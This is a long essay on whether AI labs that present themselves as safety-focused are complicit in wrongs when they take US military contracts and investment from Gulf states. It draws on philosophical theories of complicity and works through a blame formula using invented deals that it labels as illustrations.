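# The ethics of complicity when safety-focused AI companies take military contracts and Gulf investment

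## The contracts, the investments and the moral question

Complicity is responsibility for one's part in a wrong that someone else commits. Familiar examples include getaway drivers, arms dealers and the bankers of dictators. Critics now make the same accusation against companies that say they build the most capable AI systems partly to make the technology safe, but also sell it to the US armed forces or take investment from Persian Gulf monarchies. The companies answer that they need to stay at the frontier and keep some influence over how AI develops. Whether that justifies the deals depends partly on their terms and partly on what complicity is, and people who argue about it often fail to separate these two questions.

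### Which companies make the claim

A safety-focused lab is a company that builds frontier AI (models at or near the limit of what is possible) and names making AI safe as a main reason it exists. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fits this definition best. Its *Making AI systems you can rely on* calls it "an AI safety and research company". Its home page, *AI research and products that put safety at the frontier*, describes it as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a declared public purpose) "dedicated to securing [AI's] benefits and mitigating its risks". Outsiders take the claim fairly seriously. *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, credits Anthropic with more than soundbites because it trains Claude on a written set of ethical principles.

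OpenAI fits the "safety-focused" label more loosely. It began as a nonprofit with the mission "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", as quoted in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). That mission commits it to benefit, and to safety only if one assumes that an unsafe system would benefit nobody. When it launched its government business, though, OpenAI (2025) promised agencies "powerful tools that are safe, and secure".

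Google does not meet the definition of a safety-focused company. It was a search company long before it sold a chatbot, and the phrase "secure, scalable, and responsible AI solutions" in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) describes a product. Google is still a useful comparison because it does much the same military business without having been founded on a claim about safety. If a contract is wrong for Anthropic and fine for Google, the difference has to lie in what Anthropic has said about itself, and the complaint is then about hypocrisy or a broken promise. Neither implies complicity, and a firm can be complicit in a massacre without ever having mentioned safety.

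### The dealings since 2024

According to The Intercept, OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" use until 2024, and Google dropped its own ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in 2025. In July 2025 Anthropic said that its first national security deployments had begun more than a year earlier, and that Palantir, a defence software company, had built Claude into workflows on classified networks. In a later statement Anthropic said it was the first frontier AI company on those networks and listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses.

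The larger awards came through the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Pentagon's office for adopting AI. CDAO (2025) announced four of them on one day. Google then supplied the first model for GenAI.mil, the military's internal AI platform, as Google Cloud (2025) announced that December, and ChatGPT joined it in 2026, as Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, reports. Two announcements cover classified work: OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, which Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a letter to the defence secretary, Warren (2026), dates to 1 May. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

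The main Gulf investor is MGX, an AI investment vehicle controlled by Abu Dhabi's royal family. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* reports that MGX invested in two of Anthropic's funding rounds, and Anthropic (2026) gives the size and purpose of the later one. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a 2025 memo that without Middle Eastern capital it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier".

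| Date | Parties | Sum | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By July 2024 | Anthropic and US national security agencies, partly through Palantir | Not published | Fast processing and analysis of complex data | Anthropic |
| 16 June 2025 | OpenAI and the Pentagon's AI office | Up to $200 million | Administrative work, including health care and purchasing data, and cyber defence | OpenAI |
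| 14 July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with the Pentagon's AI office | Up to $200 million each | AI agents for "a variety of mission areas" | CDAO |
| 9 December 2025 | Google and the Department of War | Not published | Gemini for unclassified work, open to 3 million personnel | Google Cloud |
| 27 February 2026 | OpenAI and the Department of War | Not published | Classified use for "all lawful purposes", with three red lines | OpenAI |
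| 1 May 2026 | Google, OpenAI and six other companies with the Department of War | Not published | Classified networks, for "lawful operational use" | War Department; date from Warren |
| Late August 2026 | OpenAI and xAI with the Department of War | Not published | ChatGPT and Grok alongside Gemini on GenAI.mil | Lopez |
| February 2026 | Anthropic and investors including MGX | $30 billion round; MGX's share not published | Staying at the frontier (Amodei's general reason for seeking Gulf capital) | The Intercept; The Decoder |
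| 28 May 2026 | Anthropic and investors including MGX | $65 billion round; MGX's share not published | Safety and interpretability research, more computing power | Anthropic; MGX from The Intercept |

Gulf money had also reached both labs earlier. In January 2025, OpenAI named MGX as one of the first equity funders of Stargate, its data-centre venture. The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's September 2025 funding round.

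Anthropic is missing from the military rows for 2026 because it refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon blacklisted it as a supply chain risk in March, and a federal appeals court upheld that label on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's petition for a rehearing was still pending on 20 November, according to Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). By September the military had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models, according to a Pentagon official cited in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The refusal and the blacklisting do not undo whatever Anthropic contributed earlier.

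A contract's ceiling is the most the government may pay. On OpenAI's June 2025 contract, it paid $2 million up front, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI bags $200M Pentagon contract to explore defense industry AI applications* (2025). That contract and OpenAI's place in the July announcement are probably one award, since the office and the ceiling are the same. The amounts are small beside the companies' other business. Anthropic put its annualized revenue above $47 billion in May 2026, so its $200 million ceiling is less than half a percent of a year's sales at that rate. Standing with the government is worth far more than the contract, since Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions in lost business.

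OpenAI described its June 2025 contract as help with paperwork, health care and cyber defence. In its notice of the same award, quoted by SiliconANGLE, the Defense Department said OpenAI would build prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". Both descriptions can be true, but the wider one is needed to judge complicity, because what matters morally is what the customer may do with the product. With GenAI.mil, the risk is reading too much into the scale of military use. More than 1.3 million people used it in its first five months, by the War Department's count, but most of that use is presumably office work that wrongs nobody.

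### Two directions

Under a military contract, a lab supplies a good deal of help as well as a capability. The Intercept sued for the July 2025 contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The four companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage", advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, forecast the risks of their own models and join officers in tabletop exercises. In return, they could receive briefings on missions and threats. A February 2026 amendment lets OpenAI place engineers with combatant commands. A company that helps a customer use its product is more directly involved in what the customer does with it than a company that only sells the product.

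Working closely with a customer can count in a lab's favour, though. Under the same contracts, Google teaches seminars on responsible use, and an engineer on site may catch a mistake that a distant vendor would never hear about. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, is unpersuaded and told The Intercept that companies reporting on the risks of their own products have a conflict of interest.

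In an investment, the lab receives money and gives the investor a share of future profits, some association with its good name, and perhaps access to its people or technology. There is little evidence of special access. The Intercept found internet records suggesting that MGX and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI firm and founding partner in MGX, had set up their systems so that staff could use Claude, but any paying customer can do the same. The Intercept also thinks MGX's holding is probably small and its influence limited. That would make it close to a passive stake, a minority shareholding without board seats or control over the company's decisions.

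The worries therefore differ. With a contract, people fear what the customer will do next with the lab's product, whereas with an investment, many of the wrongs have already happened. The US State Department's human rights report for 2024 cites credible reports of disappearances and arbitrary detention in the United Arab Emirates, whose capital is Abu Dhabi. The charge is that Anthropic, though it did not cause those abuses, profits from a fortune such a government controls, adds to that fortune, and lends its owners some respectability. A remedy for one problem may therefore do nothing for the other. A usage limit, a term that bars a customer from using a model for a stated purpose, does not affect the dividends an investor receives, and keeping an investor off the board does not stop a military customer from using the model in an airstrike.

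### Principals, accomplices, justifications and excuses

Suppose Dan wants to rob a petrol station and asks to borrow his neighbour Ruth's car. If he carries out the robbery, he is the *principal*, the person, state or company that commits the wrong. If Ruth lent him the car knowing his plan, she is an *accomplice*, someone who contributes to the principal's wrong without committing it, and she is responsible for lending the car.

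The case gets harder, and closer to the labs' position, if Ruth only suspects that Dan is planning a robbery. He has robbed before, but he says he is visiting his mother, and most weekends he does. A military is roughly this kind of customer. Nearly everything it does with a language model may be innocent or even admirable, and the lab cannot easily tell which uses are not. The lab is the possible accomplice, and the possible principal is the US government in the contracts and the government of Abu Dhabi or Qatar in the investments.

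A *pro tanto wrong* (the Latin means "to that extent") is an act with a real moral reason against it, which stronger reasons may outweigh. Breaking a promise to pick up a friend from the airport is an example. Even if the driver had somewhere more important to be, the friend can fairly complain, and the driver owes her at least an apology. Calling a contract or an investment a pro tanto wrong leaves open whether the lab should have accepted it.

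A *justification* is a reason that makes an act right, all things considered. A passer-by who smashes a stranger's car window to rescue a baby from the heat has a justification, and she should do the same if it happens again. An *excuse* is a reason to blame someone less, or not at all, for an act that was still wrong. A man who screams at a colleague after three nights without sleep may have an excuse, but he should not do it again.

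Companies under pressure tend to blur justification and excuse. "We had no choice" can mean that every alternative was worse, which is a justification, or that anyone would have given in to the same pressure, which is an excuse. A lab with a justification may renew the contract next year in good conscience, while a lab with only an excuse should be looking for a way out of it.

### Three questions to keep apart

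A charge of complicity against a lab raises three questions:

1. Is there a principal wrong: has the government done, or is it likely to do, something wrong?
2. Does the lab contribute to that wrong?
3. If it does, is the contribution justified or excused?

An American airstrike on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran killed 120 schoolchildren, The Intercept reports. Whether the strike was wrong is a question in the ethics of war, and the answer depends on what the planners knew, how much care they took and whether the war itself was just. Whether Anthropic contributed is first a question of fact. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei if his company's tools had played a part, he said he did not know. Whether a contribution could be justified depends on matters beyond the strike, such as what else the military did with Claude and what it would have done without it. A person could therefore be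 certain that the strike was wrong without knowing whether Anthropic contributed or whether a contribution could be justified.

In public argument, people often answer one of these questions as if that settled another. A critic who documents repression in the Emirates has shown that there is a principal wrong, but still has to explain how taking MGX's money contributes to it. A defender who replies that the money pays for safety research has offered a justification for taking it, but has not shown that none was needed. OpenAI tries to justify its classified contract by saying that the US military "absolutely needs strong AI models". It also denies that it could contribute to one particular wrong, saying that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because they run only in the cloud.

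The 2026 agreements permit lawful use, but lawful acts can be wrong, and Warren points out that no law forbids the department to use lethal autonomous weapons in war. She had seen almost nothing of the May agreements and asked for their full terms by 20 July 2026. Because the terms and MGX's share have not been published, some questions about what the labs contribute to can only be answered conditionally for now. For example, if a contract allows a particular use, the lab is helping with that use.

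If there is no principal wrong, there is no complicity, but the lab may still have done something wrong of its own. Suppose Ruth lends Dan the car fully expecting a robbery, but he loses his nerve and drives to his mother's instead. Ruth isn't an accomplice, but she was still reckless with other people's safety. A lab that sells to an army without asking what the army intends is open to the same criticism, even if the army does nothing wrong.

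## What makes someone complicit in another's wrong

Suppose Ruth wants Dan to succeed in robbing a petrol station, so she lends him her car and he drives it there. Most people would call her an accomplice, but there are two possible explanations why. One is that she joined in, because she meant to do her part in the robbery. The other is that she helped, because Dan used her car to carry it out. People who join in usually help as well, so it rarely matters which explanation is right. But it matters a good deal for a company that sells AI to an army, because the company may help with things it never meant to join.

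### Joining in

Christopher Kutz (2000), in *Complicitous Accountability*, treats everyone who took part in the Allied firebombing of Dresden in February 1945 as implicated in the firestorm. According to Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, about 8,000 men flew in 1,000 aircraft and probably killed 35,000 civilians. (Historians now put the toll at up to 25,000.) Kutz assumes that the raid was wrong and did nothing to win the war. But the death toll would have been the same if 999 planes had flown, so each airman can truthfully say that he made no difference and had no control over the outcome.

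Kutz rejects most people's assumption that a person is accountable for a harm only if she made a difference to it and had some control over it. On that assumption, no member of the crews is accountable for the firestorm. Kutz replaces it with what he calls the Complicity Principle, which Pauer-Studer sets out in full in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018). Under this principle, the *basis* of accountability is participation, so I am accountable "for what others do" whenever "I intentionally participate in the wrong they do or harm they cause". The *object* of accountability is the whole result, so I am accountable for "the harm or wrong we do together", and this holds "independently of the actual difference I make".

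A person participates, in this sense, by acting on a participatory intention, which is the intention to do their part in something a group does together. If one friend buys wine and another buys cheese for the same picnic, each purchase makes sense only as part of the picnic, and afterwards either friend can say "we had a picnic". A navigator who plots a course to Dresden can likewise say "we bombed Dresden", even if nobody can trace a single death to his plane.

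This does not make every airman guilty of thousands of murders. Participation meets only what Kutz calls a "threshold condition". It makes a participant accountable in some form, which depends on her position and on who is holding her to account. Levine thinks nobody should accuse the crews of homicide. But unlike someone who was at home in Iowa that night, they owe regret, remembrance and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with Germany after the war.

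Critics argue that an intention is not enough to make someone blameworthy for a death it did not help to cause. If a bomber crew set out for Dresden, got lost in cloud and dropped its bombs in the North Sea, it would have acted on the same intention as the other crews. Under the Complicity Principle, its members would therefore be among the people who burned the city. They are certainly to blame for trying, but we can blame them for that without holding them responsible for what the other crews did. Kutz's defenders can reply that the threshold allows a mild response to this crew, and that it was still part of the raid because others were counting on it. That reply is persuasive mainly because a plane that others count on probably does help them, by drawing fire or steadying their nerves. Without even that help, it is hard to see what the lost crew shares with the rest beyond a bad intention.

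The account also depends on knowing what people intend, and people accused of complicity tend to describe their intentions favorably. Kutz discusses Miriam, a pacifist who works in a university lab on Defense Department-funded technology that will probably be used in weapons. Miriam says she only works in the lab. Kutz answers that her work there can't be explained without attributing to her an intention directed at the department's goal. Pauer-Studer thinks this answer relies too heavily on psychology, because some people deceive themselves so well that they feel no inner conflict. She would instead ask whether Miriam's account of her job is coherent given the institution it serves. Every professional role has a standard for doing it well. If the institution makes that standard impossible to meet, a person cannot clear herself by appealing to the role.

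Her example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the SS's own courts. Morgen prosecuted camp officers for corruption and unauthorised killings, and he persuaded a court to issue a warrant against Adolf Eichmann over stolen diamonds. He was shocked to discover the extermination of the Jews and had no intention of taking part in it, so it is hard to call him complicit on Kutz's account. Pauer-Studer holds that he was. Morgen's defence was that he had been a judge serving justice, but he worked in a system where Hitler's orders were law and no court could deliver justice. Her test has an advantage over Kutz's because it can find a person complicit despite good motives. However, she designed it for people inside an institution, and a supplier is outside it.

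### Helping

In *Complicity and Causality*, John Gardner (2007) argues that no one can be implicated in a wrong without affecting it. He holds that principals and accomplices both make a difference, and that accomplices do so by "making a difference to the difference that principals make". A man who pays a hitman to kill his enemy causes the killing, but he is an accomplice rather than the killer because his contribution runs through the hitman's choice. An accomplice's help must also reach the principal, so someone who shouts encouragement that nobody hears has only tried to be an accomplice.

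Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, doubts that it makes much moral difference whether a person causes harm through someone else's choice. Suppose one man asks a friend to commit a murder and thinks there is a 60 percent chance the friend will do it. Another man builds a killing machine that works 60 percent of the time. If both victims die, Bazargan-Forward says, the two men are liable on exactly the same basis. A customer's free decision to misuse a product would then not by itself excuse the company that supplied it. The company would have to ask how likely the misuse was, just as it would ask how likely a machine was to malfunction.

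The trouble with a causal account is that it seems to let everyone go when there is more than enough help. No airman made a difference to the number of deaths at Dresden, so on a strict test none of them contributed. Gardner considers someone who lends a burglar tools he did not need. The lender has added to the world a burglary to which she contributed and removed one to which she did not. He argues that these do not cancel out, because only the burglary she helped with is hers to answer for. (He says much the same to the arms dealer who claims that someone else would have made the sale.)

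This answer is incomplete, because lending the burglar a hat also changes which burglary takes place, and nobody would call the hat a contribution. Gardner needs a way to distinguish the tools from the hat. Bazargan-Forward describes a theory of causation that can supply one. On this theory, a cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the result. Any plane that bombed the city belongs to some group of planes just large enough to start the firestorm, and that group would have been too small without it. So each crew helped to cause the fire, even though the city would have burned without that crew. The burglar's tools also count as a cause by this test, but the hat doesn't, because it isn't a necessary part of any set of conditions that was enough to produce the burglary.

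Someone can seem complicit in a wrong without having helped to cause it. Bazargan-Forward imagines a villain who collects hundreds of small donations to hire an assassin and receives far more than he needs. One donation is never spent, yet most people would say the donor shares the blame for the murder. Bazargan-Forward explains this by saying that she authorised the killing. When someone agrees to act at your request towards a goal you have set, you can be liable for what he foreseeably does in pursuit of it, whether or not you caused him to do it. Under a military contract, authority runs mostly from the ministry to the supplier, since the ministry tells the supplier what it wants. Authorisation therefore adds little to the case against a supplier unless the two are working towards a shared goal.

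### Guns, directions and applause

The philosopher Gregory Mellema offers a simpler way to sort cases, distinguishing three forms of complicity. In *An ethical defense of safer supply*, a paper about prescribing addictive drugs to people who depend on them, Krieger (2026) illustrates the three with a murder in which Pat kills Zed. Red *enables* the murder if he sells Pat the gun, because he supplies a key ingredient, even if Pat could have bought a gun elsewhere or used a kitchen knife. Red *facilitates* it if he tells Pat where to look for Zed, which makes the killing more likely. He *condones* it if he encourages Pat or otherwise endorses the murder, openly or by implication.

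At Dresden, the armourers who loaded the bombs enabled the raid, and a forecaster who reported clear skies would have facilitated it. An editor who praised it the next morning would have condoned it. Gardner's account easily covers the armourers and the forecaster, but it covers the editor only if his praise affects what the air force does next. Kutz's account doesn't cover the editor either, because he was not taking part in anything. This matters for the Gulf investments because the complaint that a lab makes an autocratic government look respectable is largely a complaint about condoning.

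People can disagree about which form a given contribution takes. Krieger reports that defenders of clean-needle programmes have compared the needles to a baseball cap that Red gives Pat, which has no bearing on the crime. Krieger disagrees, because the programme supplies a key ingredient when someone overdoses with one of its needles, even if such programmes reduce drug use overall. Similarly, a language model is like the baseball cap when it writes the canteen menu at an air base, but much closer to a gun when it ranks targets. Its contribution depends on how a particular harm came about, so a description of the product is not enough to determine it. Identifying which of Mellema's forms a contribution takes also does not establish how bad it is, a question that Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin have treated in most detail.

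### A model sold for logistics

Imagine a company that sells a general-purpose language model to a defence ministry. It wants the ministry to use the model only for logistics, such as ordering spare parts, planning fuel deliveries and scheduling transport. Months later, the ministry's air force wrongfully bombs a village. Whether the company is complicit depends on what the model was doing.

Suppose first that it scheduled the trucks that brought the bombs to the airfield. The company is complicit on both accounts. Kutz would treat it like Miriam, because delivering bombs to an air force makes no sense except as part of fighting. Gardner would say the deliveries helped. The ministry kept to the use the company wanted, so calling that use "logistics" is no defence here.

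Now suppose that officers, without telling the company, used the model to pick the village out of surveillance reports. On Gardner's account the company plainly contributed to the bombing, whatever it wanted. That is not quite a final verdict, because Gardner says that intention and knowledge also matter and that some questions of justification come before calling anyone an accomplice. (The usual order, which asks about justification only after finding a contribution, is easier to follow and need not change the outcome.)

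Kutz's verdict is less clear, because it depends on which joint project the company meant to join. Choosing and bombing targets is part of fighting the war but not of supplying the army, and the Complicity Principle does not specify where one project stops and another starts. Kutz leans towards a broad reading. He imagines an engineer who designs control modules and has reason to believe that his employer puts them in land mines as well as consumer goods. Kutz calls the engineer complicit because he keeps working with the company despite his doubts about its aims. Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, goes further and extends the principle from intentional to knowing participation. On that version, a company that learns of the targeting and keeps supplying the ministry is complicit in what follows, while one that the ministry has deceived is not.

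In a third version, the model ordered boots and had nothing to do with the bombing. Gardner would clear the company of complicity in that attack. Kutz might not, if the company had meant to do its part in the war. Gardner seems right about a business that merely sells boots, but less so about one that has signed up to help an army win, even if its product was not used that day. In 2025, the four labs promised to "improve military advantage", which is hard to interpret as merely selling ordinary supplies.

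The two accounts also call for different evidence. To show that a lab contributed to a strike, one has to know what its model did, which is usually secret. Even Amodei could not say whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in the Iran strike. A contract and some evidence of what the company knew may be enough to show that it participated, so outsiders will often be able to show participation long before they can show causation. Levine points out that Kutz treats complicity as a responsibility in addition to whatever a person owes for harm she directly caused. A lab can therefore be responsible in both ways, and disproving one charge does not disprove the other.

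### The company and its staff

A company can be an accomplice in its own right. It has a legal form, aims and procedures for making decisions, which are among the features Pauer-Studer lists in describing an institution as an agent. It can consider a contract and turn it down, as Anthropic did when it refused to drop its two bans. It can also be at fault when none of its employees is much to blame. One team may know what the model can do and another what the customer wants, but neither may know enough to see the danger. Each team then has a much better excuse than a company that never arranged for them to talk.

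Employees are complicit, if at all, in what their company does, and through it in what the customer does. Pauer-Studer rejects the principle that anyone whose job forms part of an organisation's practices is complicit in its actions. She finds it too strong because some people distance themselves from the harm or try to stop it from inside, though she adds that staying in the job may still compromise them. Kutz and Gardner would probably rank a lab's staff by complicity in much the same order. The executive who signs a military contract and an engineer whom the company places with a combatant command would be near the top, while the canteen cook would be barely complicit.

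It is harder to say whether a safety researcher is complicit. She may say that her work makes the model less dangerous whoever buys it. This defence passes Pauer-Studer's test as long as the company leaves her work some chance of succeeding. It would fail if managers overrode every serious finding to meet a delivery date. The company's sale to an army does not by itself put her in Morgen's position, since an army may want reliable software as much as any other buyer.

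### Implication without blame

Many AI researchers have never worked for a lab with a military contract, but they may still be what Michael Rothberg (2019), in *The Implicated Subject*, calls implicated subjects. Such people "contribute to, inhabit, inherit, or benefit from regimes of domination" without having started or controlled them. They are neither victims nor perpetrators, and a court could not indict them. Rothberg's opening example is a website that appeared after a jury acquitted the man who had killed Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager, in Florida in 2012. Hundreds of people posted messages there under the title "We Are Not Trayvon Martin", many of them white Americans describing the privileges they enjoyed in the society in which he died.

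In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) apply the idea to their own profession, AI research. They note that the Pentagon has funded AI research since the 1960s, and that the potential value of its AI-related spending rose from $269 million in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2023. Researchers, including academics who think of their work as basic science, receive grants, high salaries, travel and status from a field that also produces parts for weapons. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia set aside blame and guilt, and suggest that researchers refuse military funding where possible, join unions and coalitions, and protest. They expect more of a tenured professor than of an international student, who has less power and more to lose.

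The idea covers people whom the theories of complicity miss. A doctoral student who publishes a method for recognising objects in video may not intend to join a military project, and nobody may ever trace her method to a weapon. She still gains from the arrangement and can do something about it. She may be more willing to consider what she could do if nobody begins by accusing her.

But without blame there is nothing to justify or excuse, and victims cannot tell who owes them an apology or compensation, because the executive who signed the contract and the student are both implicated. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia do distinguish people by their power, but that distinction concerns what people could do next more than what they have already done. The idea therefore suits a profession better than a company. If a lab has helped with a wrongful strike, calling it implicated along with everyone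 else in the field understates its responsibility. The paper's argument also depends on Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia's conviction that killing a person is always a profound and irreparable harm. Readers who think some wars are just could accept everything the paper reports about funding and still deny that the researchers are implicated in a wrong.

Of the remedies it recommends, staff protest has the clearest record. In 2018 Google employees campaigned against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for software to analyse drone footage. Some resigned, and Google did not renew the contract. After Google and Amazon signed cloud contracts with the Israeli government and military, workers started No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign that has held sit-ins at the companies' offices and was still active in 2026. According to Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, a similar campaign at Microsoft, No Azure for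 Apartheid, helped make the company reduce its ties with the Israeli military.

So employees sometimes have real leverage, which makes it harder for them to say that they had no control over the contracts. But the gains may not last, as Google has since dropped its ban on AI for weapons and joined the Pentagon's classified agreements. An engineer who marched against Maven and stayed at Google now works for a company that does what she marched against. On Kutz's account, she remains part of the group despite her objections as long as she keeps doing her part, while on Gardner's, her complicity depends on whether anything she builds reaches the military.

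## How degrees of complicity are measured

An executive who signs a contract for targeting software and an engineer whose code ends up in the same army's spare-parts system may both be complicit in a wrongful strike, but few people would blame them equally. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin develop the most detailed method for telling such cases apart. They first ask whether someone is complicit at all. If she is, they ask how bad the wrong was, how responsible she was for helping, how much she helped and how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose. They combine the answers in a formula, which they offer as a "decision heuristic", or rule of thumb.

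### The threshold

A person is responsible for complicity only if she contributes to someone else's wrong voluntarily and not by accident, knowing that she is contributing and that the act is wrong. Culpable ignorance counts as knowledge. Lepora and Goodin define it as not knowing something that one could and should have found out. If Ruth suspects that Dan is planning a robbery and lends him the car without asking about it, her ignorance doesn't excuse her. A lab that cannot monitor what an army does on classified networks is in a similar position if it could have asked before signing the contract.

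A contributor can be complicit without wanting the wrong to happen. Soyo_Kim (2025), in *Lepora and Goodin (2013). On Complicity and Compromise (5) Responsibility for Complicity*, quotes Lepora and Goodin's example of a wife who drugs her husband so that she can see her lover. A doctor who knows the plan prescribes the drugs for a huge fee. He has no interest in the affair, and would be delighted if she lost the prescription and had to pay him for another. He is still complicit, and so is a supplier that cares only about being paid. Kutz would ask whether the doctor meant to take part in a shared project. Lepora and Goodin think this test is too strict, because people can contribute to a project from outside it. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to his troop's project without joining the troop.

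Anyone over the threshold has "a case to answer", but may have a good answer. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, apply the idea to doctors whose fertility clinics push expensive extra treatments with little evidence behind them. A doctor who provides the treatments can answer by challenging the practice, reducing her part in it, or openly justifying what she does while raising her concerns. Whether she is to blame overall depends partly on which of these she does and whether she is sincere.

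### Less than complicity, and more

Some people are close to a wrong without contributing to it. In their précis of the book, Lepora and Goodin give the example of pardoning a wrong that is wholly in the past. Looking the other way, keeping a wrongdoer company or being nearby can also contribute nothing to the wrong. Any of these becomes complicity once it helps the wrong happen. If burglars learn that a neighbour never reports them, and burgle again because of it, the neighbour's silence has contributed to the next burglary. Mellema counts condoning as a form of complicity in itself, but Lepora and Goodin count it only if it could make some difference to what happens.

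Other people do more than contribute, and Lepora and Goodin call them co-principals because their acts are part of the wrong itself. Joseph Reagle's summary of the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, puts everyone in a gang of bank robbers in this group, including the lookout and the getaway driver, whom most people would call an accomplice. The summary also includes consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. A researcher who only invents a better facial recognition algorithm contributes to what the regime does with it but isn't a co-principal. A lab that sells the same model to everyone is more like the researcher, while one that builds a system to fit a single customer's wrongful plan is more like the consultants.

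### The four factors

*Badness* (BF) is how bad the wrong is, whatever we think of the person who committed it. Suppose Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots another woman, and Jim does. Jim has done the worse thing, but he acted under duress, so Lepora and Goodin hold that Sam is more to blame. An accomplice can therefore deserve more blame than the principal. If an airman is excused for an unlawful strike because he was obeying orders, that doesn't make the company that helped him find the target any less to blame.

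Lepora and Goodin also imagine a scientist who sells the same bomb component to two governments. One tests its bomb in the middle of the ocean and the other drops its bomb on thousands of civilians, which makes the second sale worse. But they say elsewhere that we should judge an act by what the agent could have expected at the time, so the second sale is worse in this way only if the scientist could have foreseen how the two governments would use their bombs.

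*Responsibility* (RF) depends on how voluntary the contribution was, and on whether the contributor knew, or should have known, that she was helping and that the act was wrong. If any of these is missing altogether, RF and the blame are both zero. Excuses such as duress and ignorance can therefore lower RF. Justifications don't enter the formula, because it measures only pro tanto blame. A lab that pleads government pressure is arguing for a lower RF, whereas one that points to the lives its model saved is giving a reason to contribute despite the blame.

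*Contribution* (CF) has several parts, and centrality is the most important for a supplier. Proximity depends on how many choices and accidents still lie between the contribution and the wrong. Irreversibility matters because an early act can lock in everything that follows. Timing matters because praise after a massacre can contribute only to a later one. The remaining parts are whether the contributor helped make the plan and whether she adjusts her actions to keep it on course.

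*Shared purpose* (SP) also varies by degree. The contributor may share all of the wrongdoer's purposes or only one, and may hold a shared purpose so weakly that she would have acted the same way without it.

### Centrality

Centrality is how far the wrong depends on a given contribution, across the ways it could come about. Lepora and Goodin define it by listing all the ways the wrong might happen and weighting each by its probability. They then take the ways in which the contribution is necessary:

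centrality = probability of the ways that need the contribution ÷ probability of all the ways

Suppose an air force might wrongly bomb a village in one of three ways. A language model might flag the village by mistake and officers might accept its advice (a 3 percent chance), human analysts might misread the surveillance footage on their own (6 percent), or a pilot might hit the wrong place (1 percent). The total chance of a wrongful bombing is 10 percent, and the model is necessary for 3 of those 10 points, so its centrality is 0.3.

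Because this is calculated in advance, a contribution can count even if it turns out not to be needed. A back-up assassin contributes because the first assassin's gun might jam. If four marksmen in a firing squad all hit the victim's heart, each could say that the other three would have killed him anyway, but each shot would have been necessary if the other three guns had jammed. Lepora and Goodin make the same point about the crews over Dresden.

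However, centrality is a share, so it can fall when other contributions to the risk grow. If the analysts become careless and their chance of error doubles to 12 percent, the model's centrality falls from 0.3 to 0.19, although the model endangers the village as much as before. A lab would then look less complicit for selling to a reckless army than to a careful one. Anyone using the measure should look at the 3 percent as well as the 0.3.

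### The formula and three invented deals

Reagle gives Lepora and Goodin's formula for complicit blameworthiness (CB) as:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

In their general statement, Lepora and Goodin say only that blame is a function of the four factors. The formula fits their claims that someone with no responsibility gets no blame, that a person can be blameworthy without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, and that sharing it makes her more blameworthy. But other formulas would fit these claims equally well, so the choice of where to multiply and where to add needs its own defence.

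The deals below are illustrations, and I have not drawn their numbers from any real contract or investment.

In the first case, a company's general-purpose model sorts intelligence before an unlawful air strike. The company should have seen the danger, and its wish for the army to win overlaps slightly with the purpose of the strike. In the second case, a company pays returns to a repressive state that holds a passive stake in it and barely needs the money. In the third case, a company builds a custom targeting system for the same unlawful strike.

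| Invented deal | RF | BF | CF | SP | Score | RF halved | BF or CF halved | SP halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence sorting | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.296 | 0.148 | 0.188 | 0.256 |
| Passive stake | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| Custom targeting | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.565 | 0.815 | 0.88 |

For intelligence sorting, the sum is (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.3) + (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.216 + 0.08 = 0.296. The score for custom targeting can exceed 1 because the formula adds two terms that can each reach 1 on these scales.

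Halving any single input leaves the order of the deals unchanged. Contribution and shared purpose affect that order most. The intelligence model's score would rise from 0.296 to 0.584 if it contributed as much as the custom system, and to 0.616 if its maker shared the army's purpose as much as the custom builder does. Full responsibility would raise the score only to 0.37. The stake's score would reach 0.189 if it had the intelligence model's value for contribution, but only 0.016 if it had the model's value for badness. Badness and responsibility matter less here partly because the three deals have similar values for them.

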